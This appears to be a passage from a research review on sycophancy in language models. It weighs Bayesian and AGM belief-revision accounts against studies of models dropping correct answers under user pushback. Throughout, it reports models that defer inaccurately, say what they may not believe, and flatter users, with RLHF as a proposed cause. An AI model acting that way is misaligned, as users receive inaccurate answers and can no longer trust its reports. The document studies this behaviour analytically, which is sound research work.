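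They also prove that no AGM revision operation can satisfy both the four postulates and Parikh's axiom P. The conflict affects well-motivated methods, including Mukesh Dalal's, which picks the worlds that differ from the agent's beliefs on the fewest basic sentences. A model that changes its answer twice in one conversation may therefore break a plausible rule about repeated revision because it is following a plausible rule about relevance.

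## The case that a changed answer can be a reasonable revision

When two people give different answers to the same question, at least one of them is wrong, so each has some reason to suspect their own answer. A user's disagreement is likewise some evidence that a model's answer is wrong. A model that never changed its answer or its confidence when users disagreed would be treating its answers as certain or its users' remarks as worthless. Neither is rational, because models make mistakes and users sometimes have information the model lacks.

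Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a language model's changed answer can be a reasonable revision. They say models constantly revise their answers in response to what appears in the conversation, and that this is mostly useful. On their account, sycophancy about facts is the same process, except that the model gives the user's word more weight than it deserves. They also insist on judging a revision by the support available when the model made it, not by whether the new answer is true.

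### What the model has learned

How far a model should revise its answer depends on the evidence it receives. A user's claim is like a reading from an unreliable sensor, so the input is better described as "the user says that the capital is Sydney" than as "the capital is Sydney". The same words could therefore reasonably carry more weight coming from an atlas than from a stranger.

Models give somewhat less weight to hearsay than to information presented as fact. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a short description of a scene and asked how probable a further statement about it was. Separate requests added one sentence that made the statement more or less likely, introduced half the time with "Here is something else you learned" and half with "Someone said that". With the first wording, the estimates of all 15 model configurations moved in the right direction, by 16 to 29 percentage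 points on average. With the second, 13 of the 15 moved reliably less, with a difference of 2 to 9 points. GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates moved 25.3 points with the first wording and 5.4 points less with the second.

This is at most partly sensible discounting. Hearsay also made models move in the wrong direction more often (from 9.2% to 11.7% of the time for GPT-6.1 Sol), and no reasonable discount turns evidence for a claim into evidence against it. We also can't tell from the experiment whether a discount of five points is too small, because the dataset records only which way each sentence should move a model, and judging how far it should move requires a theory of credences.

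### How far one disagreement should move a credence

Bayes' rule gives the answer for an ideal agent. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds on Canberra = old odds × P(user says Sydney | it is Canberra) / P(user says Sydney | it is Sydney)

Suppose the model has a credence of 0.9 that Australia's capital is Canberra, or odds of 9 to 1, and a user who is right 70% of the time says it is Sydney. She would say this with probability 0.3 if the capital is Canberra and 0.7 if it is Sydney. The new odds are 9 × 0.3/0.7, or about 3.86 to 1, which is a credence of 0.79. The model should be noticeably less confident but still answer Canberra.

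| What the model hears | Multiply the odds by | Credence in Canberra | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No objection | 1 | 0.90 | Canberra |
| One user who is right 70% of the time | 3/7 | 0.79 | Canberra |
| Two such users, independently | (3/7)² | 0.62 | Canberra |
| Three such users, independently | (3/7)³ | 0.41 | Sydney |
| One user who is right 95% of the time | 1/19 | 0.32 | Sydney |

The rule behind the table is that the model should change its answer after one objection only if the user's reliability, r, is greater than the model's credence in that answer, c. After the objection, the odds that the answer is right are c/(1−c) × (1−r)/r, which are below even exactly when r is greater than c. An objection from an ordinary well-informed user is therefore enough to justify a change at a credence of 0.6 but not at 0.9.

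The user is right on 70% of all questions, but she is right far less often when she contradicts the model. The probability that she says "Sydney" and is right is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and the probability that she says it and is wrong is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. She is therefore right in only about 21% of these disagreements (0.07 / 0.34). Someone who applied the 70% figure to disagreements would change the answer immediately.

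The calculation rests on several assumptions, and some of them matter a good deal:

- There are only two candidates, so every mistaken user says Sydney. If there were four candidate cities, and mistaken users spread themselves evenly over the wrong ones, "Sydney" would be seven times as likely from a user when it was true as when Canberra was, instead of 2.3 times. With the model's remaining 0.1 split evenly over the other three cities, its credence in Canberra would fall to 0.75 and its credence in Sydney would rise from 0.03 to 0.19. A popular mistake is thus weaker evidence than an unusual one, and Sydney is a popular mistake.
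- The credence of 0.9 is well calibrated, meaning that the model is right nine times in ten when it is this confident. An overconfident model ought to move further.
- The user says what she thinks, and she formed her opinion independently of whatever the model relied on.
- The model has a single credence to start from. The behaviour that Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) describe in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* is a challenge to that.

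If believing something in AGM's yes-or-no sense takes a credence of at least 0.8, the first user in the table has moved the model from believing that the capital is Canberra to having no settled belief. This is a contraction, even though the model's best guess is still Canberra. A model that says the capital is Sydney has made a revision, which takes much stronger evidence.

### Saying it again

The model should change its answer if three independent users say "Sydney", but not if one user says it three times. Once a user has said "Sydney", she will probably repeat it if the model resists, whether or not she is right, so the repetition is weak evidence. Suppose she would repeat it 95% of the time if right and 90% of the time if wrong. Her second message then multiplies the odds that the model's answer is right by 0.90/0.95, which lowers the model's credence in that answer from 0.794 to 0.785.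 If the model treated her second and third messages as new witnesses, its credence would fall to 0.41 and it would switch.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) illustrates the mistake of counting the same evidence twice with Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a story in his newspaper and buys another copy of the same paper to check it. Journalists have a norm against a subtler version of this mistake. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) explains that their two-source rule counts only independent sources, so ten papers that print one agency's report count as one source.

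Several separate checks by one person fall between copies and independent witnesses. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) works out the Bayesian treatment. Each check is new evidence, but all of them depend on the same person's reliability, and if we are unsure of that, they are weaker evidence than the same number of checks by different people. Suppose the user is equally likely to be a good checker, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right 50% of the time. Her average reliability is again 70%. Three independent people who all said Sydney would lower the model's credence in its answer to 0.41. Three separate checks by this user that all come out as Sydney lower it only to 0.57, so the model should keep its answer, though by a narrow margin.

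The evidence is mixed on whether models distinguish copies of a claim from independent confirmations. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found signs that most of the models it tested are sensitive to some forms of dependence between messages. But Jhang cites work by Schuster and colleagues in which models preferred institutional sources to individuals and social media, then reversed that preference once the less credible source's claim appeared several times. Part of the difficulty is that copies and confirmations look alike. According to *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, standard tools for measuring text similarity rate independent reports of an event as nearly as close to the original report as rewrites of it.

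### Whether models weigh the speaker

If a model changes its answer in response to evidence, the change should depend on how good the evidence seems. Shapira and colleagues tested this on two OpenAI models (the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6) and two from Anthropic (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly, added a claim that a plausible wrong option was right, and varied who made the claim.

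All four models followed false claims from sources other than the user, and they followed apparently credible sources, such as an expert or a reference work, far more often than the user. When the prompt stated how often a source had been right, the models adopted its answer more often as that figure rose. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that switched mostly chose the source's answer. This suggests that the models were not simply trying to please the user. It still had some effect when a claim came from the user, since the models adopted unsupported claims more often from the user than from a neutral third party.

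Another experiment varied who would see the model's answer. In one condition, the model was told that the user would see it and might respond. In the other, only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both conditions. Shapira and colleagues infer that the tendency does not depend on the user being there to please, but I would read the result more narrowly.

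 A habit that training has rewarded could persist when nobody is watching, so the experiment counts against deliberate flattery more than against learned deference.

Further evidence comes from the weights of two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Shapira and colleagues searched each model's billions of weights for the 1,000 that did most to support giving way to users, and set them to zero. The models gave way less often, and their general abilities hardly changed. They also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tools, including when these sources were correcting a mistake. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of models following reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original search with new examples of deference to users. The two kinds of deference therefore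 rely on partly overlapping sets of weights.

Because of this overlap, a model can look like a much better reasoner just because it changes its answers less often. On a mixture of questions that the models had first got right and wrong, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 changed its answer less often in both cases, but relative to its overall rate of change, it was hardly more selective than Sonnet 5. It also missed many corrections that it should have accepted.

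A model that shifts its answers more for more credible sources may still shift them by the wrong amount. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the shift in three small open models by telling them that a professor, a friend or a dog thought the answer was a particular option. They sampled hundreds of answers to each question with and without the hint, and compared the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of the suggested option. Bayes' rule predicts that a hint from a source of fixed reliability, whose errors fall evenly on the wrong options, will raise the log-odds by the same amount however likely the option seemed before. On average it did, at least for options with an initial probability between 10% and 90%.

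The models' answers moved in a Bayesian pattern, but by the wrong amount. A friend's hint and a dog's had nearly identical effects. On a question with four options, a source that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so its hint should have no effect, while a hint from a source that is never right should rule out the hinted option. Qwen and Gemma moved substantially *towards* the hinted option in both cases. They moved away from an option when the prompt said it was not the answer, so they could use negative information when it was explicit. The Bayesian pattern may not come from weighing evidence. In a small artificial model, the same researchers gave equal reward for following hints from an informative source and an uninformative one, and got a similar pattern, with a large shift even for the uninformative source.

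An older model did worse on a task where the evidence was other players' behaviour. *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* compared 1,084 of Llama-3.1-70B's stated beliefs in two-player poker with exact Bayesian answers. The model's updates were three to six times too large, and their size was almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence (a correlation of about 0.06). Models also err in different directions: in *Wavering Oracles* (2026), SmolLM3-3B behaved as though every explicit suggestion were fully credible, while GPT-4o-mini resisted even correct ones.

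All of these experiments that name a source test how a model reacts to a description in a prompt, such as "expert". They don't test whether the model can learn who is reliable from their record, as people do with colleagues over the years. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own design.

### Revising beliefs that the prompt supplies

Bayes' rule gives how much new evidence should change a belief about one question. The AGM postulates concern which other beliefs should change as a result, and several benchmarks test models on this.

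*AGM-Bench* is the most direct test of whether models revise beliefs rationally. It turns six postulates (Success, Consistency, Inclusion, Vacuity, Extensionality and one named Preservation in the paper), together with the Darwiche–Pearl postulates for repeated revision, into 2,400 synthetic reasoning scenarios. Seven models satisfied Success and Consistency at high rates, meaning that they accepted the new information and avoided contradicting themselves, but they systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation. Over several revisions in a row, they kept information that a later message had retracted and dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. Models trained to reason at length did better on single revisions, but their performance declined faster than that of ordinary chat models as revisions accumulated.

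These results need careful reading because the two models named in the benchmark's summary, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, date from January 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The scenarios are also synthetic, so the prompt almost certainly supplies the beliefs being tested, and a model could fail without being wrong about its own view of the world. High scores on Success aren't reassuring either, since a model that believes whatever it is told satisfies Success perfectly. *AGM-Bench* describes Preservation as the stability of unrelated beliefs. When the input contradicts what the agent believes, Parikh's axiom P requires this stability, but the basic AGM postulates don't. A model that fails Preservation in this sense may therefore be breaking a sensible rule that isn't part of AGM.

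Dhanda's *DeltaLogic* (2026) gave small models a set of premises and a question, then changed one premise and asked again. Qwen3-1.7B always revised correctly when the change added support for a conclusion, but never when it removed support or added a defeating fact. This matches the theory, in which contraction is the hard part, though Dhanda tested each model on only 20 or 30 cases and used no model larger than about four billion parameters. *ReviseQA*, presented by Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona in 2025, adds or removes facts and rules over many turns. Models at the time often failed to keep their conclusions consistent with the current facts and rules.

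Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, built a test in which the correct belief state is known at every turn. In one task, a hidden rule sorts triples of numbers. The model has a list of candidate rules, such as "the numbers ascend" or "the sum is greater than 10", and after each labelled example it must state which are still possible. Some examples are redundant, so the list should stay the same. Some messages correct an earlier example, so a rule the model had eliminated should return to the list. Others contain irrelevant chatter.

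GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus made errors on between 20% and 47% of a set of 135 such problems with chatter added. Qwen3.5-9B, tested more fully, failed 47% of the cases where it should have kept its answer and 60% of those where it should have revised it. The scoring is strict, as one bad attempt in three counts as a failure. Instructions to track the evidence carefully did not help the model on this task, but when Xu and colleagues trained it with rewards for stating the correct list, the two failure rates fell to 6% and 8%. Training it only on a different task, diagnosing faults in electrical circuits, still reduced the original rates to 31% and 34%, so some of what it learned there carried over.

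The idea that models trade stability against openness goes back to an early benchmark, Belief-R. *Belief Revision: The Adaptability of Large Language Models Reasoning* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) tested about 30 models on it and found that those that were good at revising when they should also tended to revise when they shouldn't. One of the benchmark's examples shows how much a model's score depends on the standard used to judge it. A model reads that if a woman has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to finish. It concludes that she will study late there. Then it reads that if the library stays open, she will study late there. The benchmark now counts "she may or may not" as the correct answer.

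Most people would agree, since the library might close. Yet if we read the conditionals as classical logic does, the new sentence already follows from the conclusion, so the agent has learned nothing and AGM requires it to keep its belief. A model therefore can't both give the benchmark's answer and satisfy Vacuity. The sensible reply is that people take the remark about the library to convey more than its literal content, so somebody has to interpret the input before the postulates apply.

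### When nobody can say what the right revision is

Closed puzzles have exact answers because they exclude everything outside the puzzle, but there may be no agreed answer against which to check a model's own beliefs. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about attempts to change a model's beliefs by adjusting its weights, and most of it also applies to conversations.

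Suppose an agent learns from a reliable source that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They might both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and the new fact doesn't determine which. Similarly, if the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, he might live in many other places. Probabilistic consequences are even harder to work out. Learning that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate should change how likely we think it is to be venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much.

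What an agent should conclude from evidence also depends on what it already believes. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the puzzle of whether seeing a green apple supports the claim that all ravens are black. If every raven so far has been black and only one object remains unexamined, finding that it is a green apple proves the claim. If trillions of objects remain unexamined, the apple is almost no evidence for it. Two agents can therefore respond differently to the same evidence and both be rational. So when a model draws a surprising conclusion from a user's remark, its reasoning may be faulty, or it may be reasoning well from an unusual background belief. We can't tell which without knowing the model's other beliefs.

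The requests researchers use to edit models also lack the context a person would rely on. "The Space Needle is in London" comes with no source, supporting evidence or earlier conversation. Developers want models to accept some corrections and resist others, and researchers cannot distinguish the two with a test that omits who is asking.

To get an exact standard for comparison, Hase and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on sentences about an artificial world, in which, for example, where people studied affects what jobs they are likely to have. They fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. When they edited a fact in the language model, it learned the new fact, but its probabilities for related facts consistently diverged from the Bayesian ones. An earlier project, DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?*, found that a model rationally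 adjusted its other beliefs to fit a new one only after it trained on text it had generated itself. Both results concern changes to a model's weights. When a model accepts a claim within a conversation, the claim is still in its context when it answers the next question, which makes the claim easier to reason from.

Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, found another way to avoid needing a right answer. They wrote multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, so that a model's choice doesn't reflect better or worse knowledge, and tested whether its belief stayed consistent as the text in its context grew. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, but the same models made more logical errors. A model can thus become more consistent in its beliefs without becoming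 better at reasoning from them, which is some reason to doubt that a single ability explains everything these benchmarks measure.

### What the standard condemns

Anyone who defends changed answers as reasonable revisions has to accept the same standard when it counts against a change as when it supports one. It is often unclear whether a change meets the standard, because users rarely say how reliable they are. Shapira and colleagues leave open how much weight a model should give to signals such as claimed expertise, but think it depends on the model's role and the stakes.

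*Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* states that any model, stubborn or deferential, should on average defer no more often when it is confident than when it is unsure. This holds whatever we assume about users. GPT-5.4's behaviour on business questions fits this requirement, but OLMo-2 readily drops even its firmest answers, which does not look like any reasonable policy. Dropping them would be justified only if the user were more reliable than the model was on the questions it answered best.

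Switching answers after a bare challenge is even harder to justify. "Are you sure?" is evidence of a mistake only to the extent that people ask it more often after wrong answers than after right ones. Suppose they ask it after 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, a generous assumption. The model's odds on Canberra would then fall from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, and its credence from 0.9 to 0.75. Users would have to ask the question more than nine times as often after wrong answers for it alone to bring that credence below 0.5. Even then, the question would give no indication of which city to name instead.

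## The case that the answer changes while the belief stays

A model that abandons the answer "Canberra" when a user challenges it without giving a reason has changed its answer without enough evidence. It may have lowered its credence too far, or its credence may be unchanged and it now gives an answer it doesn't believe because the user seems to want it. Similarly, an employee can go along with his manager's wrong date for a meeting without changing his own belief about the date.

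If models behave like this employee, their belief set K is the same before and after the exchange, so the AGM postulates don't apply and the fault lies in the assertion. Someone who asserts a sentence presents herself as believing it, which is why "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd even though both halves could be true. Philosophers call this Moore's paradox. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on such sentences. The models mostly judged them odd, but accepted them far more often when the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. When asked what a speaker could say if her evidence supported one claim but she believed the opposite, the models chose what she believed. So models can apply the rule against saying what you don't believe, but on the view discussed here, they break it when a user objects.

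### How training on approval could produce this

The usual explanation starts with post-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, developers fit a reward model that predicts which reply people will prefer, and they then adjust the language model to produce replies that score highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. In the most common kind of reward model, the probability that people prefer reply y to reply z is

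1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))),

where r is the reward. In the ideal case, training then reweights the replies:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(β·r(y))

Here β measures how hard the developers push for reward, as opposed to keeping the model close to its starting point.

Suppose that before this training the model has a 10% chance of agreeing with "No, it's Sydney" and a 90% chance of repeating Canberra, and that the agreeing reply scores one point higher, which means that raters prefer it 73% of the time. If β is 2, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the model now agrees 45% of the time. The raters' bias has the most effect where the model already gave both replies fairly often. If the model had agreed in only one conversation in a thousand before training, the same training would have raised the figure to just 0.7%.

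The formula does not refer to what the model believes. Training makes some replies more likely and others less likely, depending on the preceding text, which includes the user's objection. Raters who have expressed no view presumably still want the answer "Canberra" when the model is simply asked for Australia's capital, so a model could easily keep that knowledge and learn not to defend it when a user objects. But training could just as well teach the model to treat users as more reliable than they are, and then the belief would change along with the answer.

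To measure how often reward favours agreement, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia took questions on which the user had voiced a mistaken view or contested the answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then sampled several replies from a model and kept the one with the highest score. On the questions where agreement scored higher, sampling more replies made the chosen one more likely to endorse the mistake. On the rest, which were the majority, more sampling made endorsement less likely, so the same pressure pushes models towards correcting the user.

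Human raters also seem to prefer agreement less strongly than this account requires. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded replies from three collections of human preferences. Raters chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and in all three collections the two replies most often agreed with the user equally. Much of the difference came from cases where the user was right. On mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the reply they prefer, and slightly negative in Community Alignment, which recruits annotators in five countries. A rater may also prefer agreement because she shares the user's mistake, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia point out, in which case she is rewarding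 what she believes is true.

Developers can make models more deferential without collecting anyone's judgments about facts. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers trained models to have a warmer manner, then tested them on questions such as "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. It was also 6.8 points higher on plain questions, which contained no opinion to agree with, so the training did more than make the models tactful.

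### What the view predicts

If a model gives way because it has learned to agree with users, its answers should depend on who objects and how. An insistent user should sway it more than a mild one who makes the same claim and gives the same reasons. The effect should disappear when the claim comes from somebody outside the conversation, since the model would not be disagreeing with the user.

The model's other beliefs should also stay the same. Accepting that Canberra is not the capital requires giving up either "parliament sits in Canberra" or "parliament sits in the capital". A model that only says Canberra is not the capital can keep affirming both when asked about them separately, even though its three answers can't all be true.

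There is some evidence that the user's identity affects models' answers. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user directly before the question, 14 models agreed inappropriately about 7 percentage points more often on average. But conversation history from a different person also increased agreement, so the models were not only tailoring their replies to the user.

### The same conflict in two framings

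Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether the effect depends on a user making the objection. They collected multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed. In one version, a model that had already answered received the other model's full reasoning as a follow-up message from the user. In the other, it received the question and both answers in a single message and had to pick the more accurate one. The arguments were the same in both versions, and the model's original answer was right in about half the cases.

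Seven of the eight models adopted the opposing answer more often when it came from a user than when they acted as judges. Llama 3.3 70B gave up 80.3% of its correct answers to a user and 43.4% as a judge, while GPT-4.1 gave up 23.5% and 13.4%. GPT-4o mini was the exception, at 26.8% and 35.7%. Averaged over all eight models and counting both right and wrong original answers, the models switched 56.1% of the time for a user and 43.6% as judges, so most of the switching remained without a user.

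The manner of the objection made a larger difference. A user who wrote only "The answer should be C" won 84.5% of the time, far more often than one who supplied a full chain of reasoning. A user whose formal message also gave only the answer, but told the model to weigh it against its earlier analysis, won 24.1% of the time. Neither message contained reasons, so the gap seems to strongly support the view that models placate users, although a model could also take "The answer should be C" as an instruction about what to write. It could then obey without changing its belief or flattering the user.

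Kim and Khashabi needed questions with known answers. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, do without them by comparing a model with itself. They ask for the probability of an outcome X, such as a negotiation ending in agreement, given some evidence E. They ask once with no opinion in the prompt, once with a named stranger predicting X, and once with the user predicting it. Their descriptive measure of sycophancy is the extra shift in log-odds when the opinion is the user's own:

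log[P_user / (1 − P_user)] − log[P_stranger / (1 − P_stranger)]

P_user and P_stranger are the probabilities that the model states for X in the two conditions. When the researchers asked each model directly for a percentage, they obtained these results:

| Model | Shift from a stranger's opinion | Extra shift when it is the user's | Extra shift as a multiple of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 | 3.2 |
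| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 | 1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 | 1.4 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.183 | 0.201 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 1.1 |

The two small Llama models behaved much as the view predicts. A stranger's opinion did not raise their estimates, but the user's raised them a lot. For GPT-4o mini, a stranger's opinion accounted for about four fifths of the total shift, and attributing the opinion to the user added little.

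BASIL's normative measure shows whether an opinion pulls a model away from its own reasoning. The model also states its prior probability for X and how likely the evidence would be if X were true and if X were false. From these Atwell and colleagues calculate P\*, the probability that Bayes' rule says the model should arrive at:

P\* = P(E|X)·P(X) / [P(E|X)·P(X) + P(E|¬X)·(1 − P(X))]

They then compare the model's typical distance from P\* in the two conditions:

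√mean[(P\* − P_user)²] − √mean[(P\* − P_stranger)²]

A positive result means the user's opinion has made the model less consistent with itself. Neither measure requires knowing the true answer, so both can be used on moral questions.

When Atwell and colleagues compared answers given with and without the user's opinion, sycophancy did not always increase the error. For GPT-4o mini, it raised the error by 0.097 in cases where the model had already overshot P\* and lowered it by 0.104 where the model had stopped short. The increase is unavoidable, because an estimate that is already too high moves further from P\* when it rises. The decrease is more interesting, because it means that an overcautious model can get closer to the right figure by deferring for no good reason. P\* is also a flawed standard, because it leaves out the user's opinion as evidence. A model that started exactly at P\*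 and gave the opinion the weight it deserved would score as less rational on this measure.

### What else changes with the speaker

Replacing the user with a third party changes the evidence and the task as well as whom the model might please, so a difference between its responses does not by itself reveal a hidden belief. "I think it's Sydney" is first-hand testimony, while "a friend thought it was Sydney" is a report of testimony, and the friend may not have seen the question. A user may also know things about her own circumstances that a stranger doesn't. When the claim comes from a third party, the model has to judge which of two answers is more accurate, whereas in a conversation with the user it has to write a useful next message.

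A better test would keep the claim and the person making it fixed and vary only whether the model's answer could please her. Shapira and colleagues came close by comparing answers meant for the user with answers meant only for a private grader, and found little difference. That result would be uninformative if the models had ignored the instruction about who would see the answer, so the researchers asked them who would receive it. They also added a side task in which one choice earned points only if the user received the message. The models correctly identified the recipient and used that information when it affected their points.

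Shapira and colleagues also varied the evidence while keeping the user as the speaker. When a user reported that a lookup tool had returned a wrong answer, most models shifted their answers nearly as much as when the tool itself returned it. This suggests that what the user claims to have found matters a great deal, not just the fact that a user is speaking. The researchers also found no consistent evidence that models' deference on facts shares a mechanism with their flattery of users' work and opinions, as it should if one general tendency to please caused all sycophancy.

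Someone who thinks the belief stays can reply that training has taught the model to placate anyone who makes an assertion, even someone who won't read the reply. This is possible, but then the view no longer predicts that the effect will disappear when a third party makes the assertion, and its defenders need other evidence that the belief remains.

### Pressure over several turns

A belief that survives under pressure might bring the old answer back once the pressure eases, or when the user objects to the new answer as well. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, followed each answer with nine repetitions of "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong". They modelled the results as a Markov chain, in which the chance of being right on the next turn depends only on whether the current answer is right.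 If a model loses a right answer with probability a on each turn, and replaces a wrong answer with the right one with probability b, its accuracy eventually settles at

b / (a + b),

wherever it started. For example, a model that loses 10% of its right answers and repairs 15% of its wrong ones on each turn will end up at 60%, even if it began at 90%.

On mathematics problems, the chain predicted that repeatedly asking "Are you sure?" would lower Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 41.4% to 25.8% in the long run, and that repeatedly saying "You are wrong" would lower GPT-4.1-nano's from 31.5% to 21.8%. When the researchers repeated the question to Gemini without a challenge, its accuracy changed by at most 2.8 points, so repetition alone does not explain the decline.

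The chain matched the models' overall accuracy closely, but it pools all the questions, so it can't show whether a model was more likely to reach the right answer if it had given that answer before. These were also weak models, and their scores were so low that they may have been guessing on many of the questions, with no underlying belief to conceal. On a much harder exam, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy rose by about 2 points from 10%, which He and colleagues attribute to random switching between options.

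GPT-4o, by contrast, tended to return to its original answer in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026). When the user simply disagreed over ten turns, it abandoned 22.7% of its correct clinical decisions, but usually only briefly, with about one round on average departing from the original answer. When the user kept naming a specific wrong answer, it changed fewer decisions, but the changes lasted longer and final accuracy was lower, at 84.1%.

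The brief changes fit a speaker who says what the moment requires and then returns to what he thinks. Random variation around a usual answer would look similar, though a dispositionalist might count a strong tendency to return to an answer as part of believing it. In the same experiment, GPT-4o changed fewer than 10% of its decisions when the user claimed to be a physician or a senior physician, which counts against the idea that models flatter important people.

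*The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models over four rounds of medical pushback. The user first expressed mild confusion, then restated a misconception, then offered a personal anecdote, and finally questioned the AI's credibility. The paper measures resistance, the share of cases in which the model has not changed its answer by a given turn. On diagnostic case reports, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 94.2% of its original diagnoses through all four rounds, while Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 4.7%. Haiku had already changed more than half of its diagnoses after the first round, when the user expressed only confusion. GPT-5 kept 83.3% of its diagnoses but only 17.4% of its answers to research questions with the options yes, no and maybe.

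On those research questions, the OpenAI models gave up correct answers more readily than incorrect ones. GPT-5 abandoned 88.4% of its correct answers and 68.4% of its incorrect ones. A model that weighed evidence well should do the opposite. In Kim and Khashabi's experiments, every type of rebuttal succeeded more often against wrong answers than right ones. But the medical researchers noticed that models tended to choose "maybe" and stick to it. If many of the wrong answers were "maybe", which is hard to argue against, that would explain part of the difference.

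It is hard to tell from this study how much of the change was sycophancy. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* points out that Kim and colleagues treat the first answer as the model's assessment and any later change as sycophantic. They also have no condition in which a third party makes the same objection. Models change some answers even when the user makes no counterclaim. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), "Are you sure?" alone changed 4% to 11% of answers, while pressing a false claim changed 15% to 34%.

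Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, separate a model's general readiness to concede from its ability to tell good objections from bad ones. They apply the same types of pressure when the user is right and when she is wrong, and calculate

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of correct challenges that the model accepts, F is the share of incorrect challenges that it accepts, and z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that accepts 84% of correct challenges and 50% of incorrect ones has a d′ of about 1. So does a model that accepts 50% and 16%. The latter looks much less sycophantic, but it is no better at recognising when the user is right.

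Basta and colleagues tested seven models, and only the two GPT-6 models discriminated well. More forceful wording made little difference, but citing a source that the model couldn't check made five of the seven more likely to concede. If models conceded mainly to placate users, we would expect forceful wording to matter more. The effect of citations suggests that the models were weighing evidence, but badly.

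### When the model can see its earlier answer

Models can also be too reluctant to change their answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues from Google DeepMind and University College London asked Gemma 3 12B which of two figures was the latitude of a given city, and measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options. Then they asked again, either showing Gemma its first answer or replacing it with "xx". Since the model has no other memory of its answer, this hid the answer completely, which would be impossible with people. The second prompt could also include advice from a fictitious language model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%.

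Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden from it and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the advice contradicted its answer, the figures were 85.0% and 39.2%. Showing Gemma its own answer raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, although this gave it no new information about the city. The reluctance to change disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model. When they planted a wrong answer to an easy question about which number was even, Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying the visible answer.

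Gemma also gave far too much weight to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, contrary advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it only about 1.1 times as far. Even when the adviser was right only 50% of the time, Gemma usually switched to the adviser's answer if its own initial confidence was below about 0.77.

The contrary advice came from another model, which is evidence that the tendency isn't specifically about pleasing users. A flatterer would also probably overreact to agreement, not just to disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have made models too deferential to any user or agent. Training would then still explain the tendency, but the deference would not depend on who is in the conversation.

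Gemma may have kept its belief even though its confidence fell. The researchers measured confidence by the probability that Gemma would give a particular answer, and that probability would also fall if Gemma were merely going along with its adviser.

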